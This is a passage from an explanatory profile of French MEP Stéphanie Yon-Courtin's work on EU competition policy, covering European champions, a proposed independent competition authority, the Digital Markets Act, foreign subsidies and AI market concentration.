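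These changes helped produce a majority of 501 to 61, with 95 abstentions. All 50 Greens who voted were in favour, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Competition policy*, although Giegold had been concerned about champions six years earlier. All 74 Renew members who voted were also in favour. Most of the votes against and abstentions came from the far right.

### An authority outside the Commission

The bolder proposal in her 2026 draft was an independent European competition authority. It would have handled antitrust, mergers, state aid, consumer policy and digital enforcement, according to MLex's *EU lawmaker calls for 'independent European Competition Authority'* (2026). The Commission now does most of this work. It also proposes laws and negotiates trade deals, and its members are mostly former politicians.

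After the July vote, she argued that this is how competition decisions become political. *Competition policy*, a Renew press release (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026), quotes her as wanting an authority that "wouldn't flinch when Trump calls". She pointed out that national competition authorities, like the French one where she had worked, are independent of their governments.

In France and Germany, a minister can overrule the competition authority's merger decisions in the public interest. The French economy minister did so in 2018 to protect jobs at a maker of ready meals. This arrangement has some merit, because the authority can give an honest view of competition while a politician takes open responsibility for departing from it.

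Her proposal would also make European champions harder to create. An authority that ignored requests from Washington would have to ignore requests from Paris too, and European governments have usually been the ones asking for mergers to be approved. If she wants both politically independent enforcement and more champions, the mergers that create them would have to be approved on their merits.

MEPs asked only for an impact assessment of the idea, including how such an authority would answer to the Parliament. The EU treaties give the Commission its main competition powers, so even after a favourable assessment, moving all of them would probably require a treaty change, which every member state would have to ratify.

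### The Digital Markets Act

The EU adopted the DMA because ordinary competition law was slow. An authority normally has to define a market, then prove that a company dominates it and has abused that position. The DMA instead gives the largest platforms a list of duties in advance. A company becomes a gatekeeper if it has a large and lasting position in a "core platform service", such as a search engine or an app store, that businesses need to reach their customers. At the end of 2025 there were seven gatekeepers with a total of 23 such services, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

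Andreas Schwab, a German Christian Democrat, was the Parliament's rapporteur on the DMA because IMCO led on the file. The title page of his draft, *Projet de rapport sur la proposition de règlement du Parlement européen* (Schwab, 2021), lists Yon-Courtin as rapporteur for ECON's opinion and Carlos Zorrinho as rapporteur for the industry committee's. Short biographies and news reports sometimes call Yon-Courtin the Parliament's rapporteur on the DMA, as in Agence Europe's *DMA, draft report for opinion by Stéphanie Yon-Courtin submitted to vote*.

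She had more influence than most opinion rapporteurs because ECON was an "associated" committee, which gave it a stronger say over the parts of the law closest to its field. Parltrack, a site that collects the Parliament's records, lists 105 amendments to the DMA under her name in *105 Amendments of Stéphanie YON-COURTIN related to 2020/0374(COD)*. Several MEPs can sign one amendment, so she may not have written all of them.

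ECON's opinion, *Avis de la commission des affaires économiques et monétaires* (Yon-Courtin, 2021), would have covered more services and brought more companies under the rules, sooner. The table compares some of its main requests with the Commission's original proposal and the 2022 law.

| Issue | Commission's proposal | ECON's opinion | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsers and digital assistants | Not listed as core services | Both listed | Both listed |
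| Annual EU turnover, or market value | €6.5 billion, or €65 billion | Unchanged | €7.5 billion, or €75 billion |
| Member states where the service operates | At least three | At least two | At least three |
| Years above the user thresholds | Three | Two | Three |
| Time for a company to report that it meets the thresholds | Three months | 45 days | Two months |
| Breaking up a company that keeps violating the rules | Only if milder measures would work less well or cost the company more | No preference for milder measures | No stated preference, but measures must be proportionate |
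| Users who refuse to let a gatekeeper combine their data | Less personalised option | Less personalised but equivalent option | Less personalised but equivalent option |

ECON got much of what it wanted on which services the law covers and what the Commission can do to companies that break it, but not on the thresholds. Other committees were working on the same passages, so ECON shares the credit for the changes that survived.

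The small addition in the last row has since mattered in a case against Meta, which offered Facebook and Instagram users a choice between letting it combine their data for advertising and paying for a subscription. The Commission found that this broke the DMA because users had no equivalent service that used less of their data, and it fined Meta €200 million in April 2025.

In the plenary debate of December 2021, Schwab also gave ECON some credit on "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a small one to stop it from becoming a rival (European Parliament, *Законодателен акт за цифровите пазари (разискване)*, 2021). Gatekeepers must now tell the Commission about their planned digital acquisitions, even small ones, but the DMA doesn't give it a general power to block them. In the July 2026 resolution, MEPs noted that companies now under the DMA had bought nearly 700 smaller ones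 since 2000, and that the Commission had received formal notice of 19. They asked for national authorities to have the power to call in deals below the usual thresholds.

In the same debate, Yon-Courtin argued for the DMA. She said that eleven years had passed between the complaint by Google's competitors and the court ruling that upheld Google's fine, while MEPs had needed barely twelve months for the new law. She wanted to set the rules at the start instead of fighting "armies of lawyers" for years. She added that European start-ups could aim for something other than being sold to one of five American companies.

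### The dispute over enforcement

By 2026 she was complaining that the Commission was not enforcing the law firmly enough. The Trump administration had been pressing the Commission to be lenient with American companies, and press reports suggested that the Commission was prepared to slow some investigations or reduce fines.

Yon-Courtin told the Parliament on 28 April that "if these revelations are confirmed, they are unacceptable", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs implore European Commission to toughen up implementation of Digital Markets Act*. She also condemned the politicisation of digital issues at the Commission, this time without attaching any condition, so she evidently found the reports credible. Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president in charge of competition, denied giving in to pressure and told MEPs to stick to the facts. Ribera defended the pace of the cases by arguing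 that decisions had to survive in court.

Two days later the European Parliament adopted a resolution, *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). MEPs objected to foreign pressure, asked for more staff and called the first fines modest. They wanted breaking the law to cost a company more than complying with it. Meta's fine, roughly half a day of its worldwide revenue, falls well short of that standard, while the DMA allows fines of up to 10% of a year's. It is unclear how Yon-Courtin voted, though the resolution is close to what she said in the debate.

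Her own report in July went further on funding. MEPs described enforcement as "suboptimal" and asked the Commission to explore a "DMA fee", which gatekeepers would pay to fund their own supervision. Large platforms already pay a similar fee under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal content and other online risks. A DMA fee would make the Commission's staffing less dependent on the yearly budget, but it would do little about political pressure, since the same commissioners would still make the decisions.

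### Champions and gatekeepers

Yon-Courtin has also worked on the Foreign Subsidies Regulation of 2022, a less disputed way to help European companies. State aid rules cover only subsidies from EU governments, so a company subsidised by Beijing or Abu Dhabi could previously outbid a European rival without a similar check. The Commission can now investigate the subsidy and, if necessary, block the takeover or public contract. The trade committee led on the regulation, and she was again ECON's opinion rapporteur, as Parltrack's *4 Opinions of Stéphanie YON-COURTIN* shows.

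She has kept to the principle since. In her 2026 report, MEPs maintained that aid the treaties bar EU governments from giving should not be allowed from other countries either. They also wanted the regulation applied more strictly to online marketplaces based outside the EU.

Looser merger rules are harder to defend, especially for someone who wants to be strict with gatekeepers, though the two positions are legally compatible. Merger control governs whether companies may combine, while the DMA regulates how a platform behaves once businesses can't avoid it, so a person can want fewer, larger telecoms companies in Europe and still want to stop Google from favouring its own services.

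The case for scale is strongest where a company has to spend heavily before it serves anyone. A network that costs €10 billion to build costs €1,000 per customer with 10 million customers and €250 with 40 million. Chip factories and large AI models have similar economics. Supporters of reform often cite former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi's 2024 estimate that the EU needed about €800 billion of extra investment a year. MEPs also worry that promising European companies that can't grow at home end up with foreign owners.

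The objection is that a company with fewer rivals can charge more and has less reason to improve. The standard example is the proposed merger of Siemens and Alstom. The Commission concluded that railways would have paid more for signalling and very high-speed trains, and that the feared Chinese competitor was unlikely to enter the European market soon. Alstom still grew by buying the rail business of Canada's Bombardier, a deal the Commission cleared with conditions in 2020.

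The effect of looser merger rules depends on the kind of merger. If a French mobile operator buys a Spanish one, customers in both countries have as many operators to choose from as before. The existing merger rules are less of an obstacle to such deals than differing national regulations and governments that don't want a foreign owner. But if two of France's four operators merge, every French customer loses an alternative. Looser rules would mostly help mergers within one country, which are also the most likely to raise prices.

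Another problem is that EU merger rules apply to companies from all countries. If the Commission gives more weight to scale and investment in innovation, Microsoft can cite those same factors when it wants to buy a European start-up. A rule reserved for European companies would avoid this, but it would support the American complaint that EU competition policy is protectionist, at a time when Yon-Courtin wants the Commission to stand up to Washington.

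She does not seem to have answered this objection directly. The closest thing to an answer is in the July resolution, in which MEPs want the Commission to ensure that any merger creating an EU champion "enhances consumer welfare", keeps markets open to new competitors and makes Europe more resilient. Taken literally, this is stricter than current law, which only requires that a merger not significantly harm competition. Supporters and opponents of champions can both quote the resolution, which is probably one reason so many of them voted for it.

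Her combination of views is workable if European companies grow mainly across borders, but much less convincing if growth means fewer competitors within each country. The final resolution leans towards cross-border growth and is closer to her 2020 "strengthen" position than her February draft was.

### AI as a question of market power

Yon-Courtin's statements on AI mostly extend her views on platforms. At a Renew event in February 2024, she warned against letting "a handful of companies control this technology", according to Agence Europe's *Stéphanie Yon-Courtin calls for artificial intelligence not to be controlled* (2024). She did not want Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft to become dominant in AI as well.

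ECON had already raised this concern in its DMA opinion of October 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. The committee warned that gatekeepers could use AI to steer people's behaviour or predict it without building a profile of each person. It also defined a digital assistant, in terms that fit today's AI agents well, as software that responds to spoken or written commands in ordinary language and carries out tasks for the user, such as searching or dealing with other digital services.

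The final law uses the term "virtual assistant" and defines it somewhat differently, requiring the software to give access to other services or control connected devices. An agent that books a hotel would probably qualify, but a chatbot that only answers questions might not. None of the 23 services under supervision at the end of 2025 was a virtual assistant.

The DMA covers AI that a gatekeeper builds into a service already under supervision, such as the AI summaries in Google's search results. In the April 2026 resolution, MEPs described these summaries, along with Gemini, Siri, Copilot and similar tools, as new gateways to information and commerce. They asked the Commission to examine whether gatekeepers use default settings or biased selection of results to promote their own products. They also worried that Google could control a purchase from the first search to the final decision, leaving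 independent shops to do little more than deliver the goods.

The DMA could also reach AI through cloud computing, because AI developers need huge amounts of computing power and often rent it. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services did not meet the numerical thresholds, but the Commission can still designate a service it considers an important gateway. In June 2026 it took the preliminary view that both should come under the DMA.

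In her July report, MEPs asked the Commission to use the next review of the DMA to consider whether the list of core services should also include AI models and chatbots. Ribera expects that review in 2029, which is very late if the concern is that a few companies will soon have an unassailable lead.

Her record is much thinner on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which bans a few uses, sets requirements for high-risk systems and makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks. Parliament adopted it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024). In June 2026 Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for a revision that simplified the law and postponed parts of it, according to its *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).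 It is unclear how Yon-Courtin voted either time.

She had no leading role in the original AI Act. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of her group, was one of its two rapporteurs. Parltrack's *36 Plenary speeches of Stéphanie YON-COURTIN* covers speeches up to spring 2024 and includes none from a debate on the AI Act. She co-signed amendments to the Parliament's 2020 reports on AI and joined its intergroup on AI and digital policy, an informal forum for members of different parties, but neither is much evidence of her own opinions.

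She appears to have said little in public about AI safety, in the sense of dangerous capabilities, unreliable systems or loss of human control. Her proposals would spread control of AI among more companies, which might make any one company less powerful but would not make the systems safer. Stronger competition could even give developers a reason to spend less time testing.

### Addictive design and cyberbullying

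Yon-Courtin has also taken an interest in the harm that platforms can do to their users, including cyberbullying and addictive design features, such as endless scrolling and autoplay, that keep people on an app for longer than they intended. More competition would not obviously fix either problem, because rival apps compete for the same attention and may copy whatever holds it best. The EU addresses these harms mainly through the DSA and consumer law. Before the 2024 election, she spoke in two plenary debates on disinformation and other harmful content under the DSA, one of them specifically on the responsibility of social platforms.
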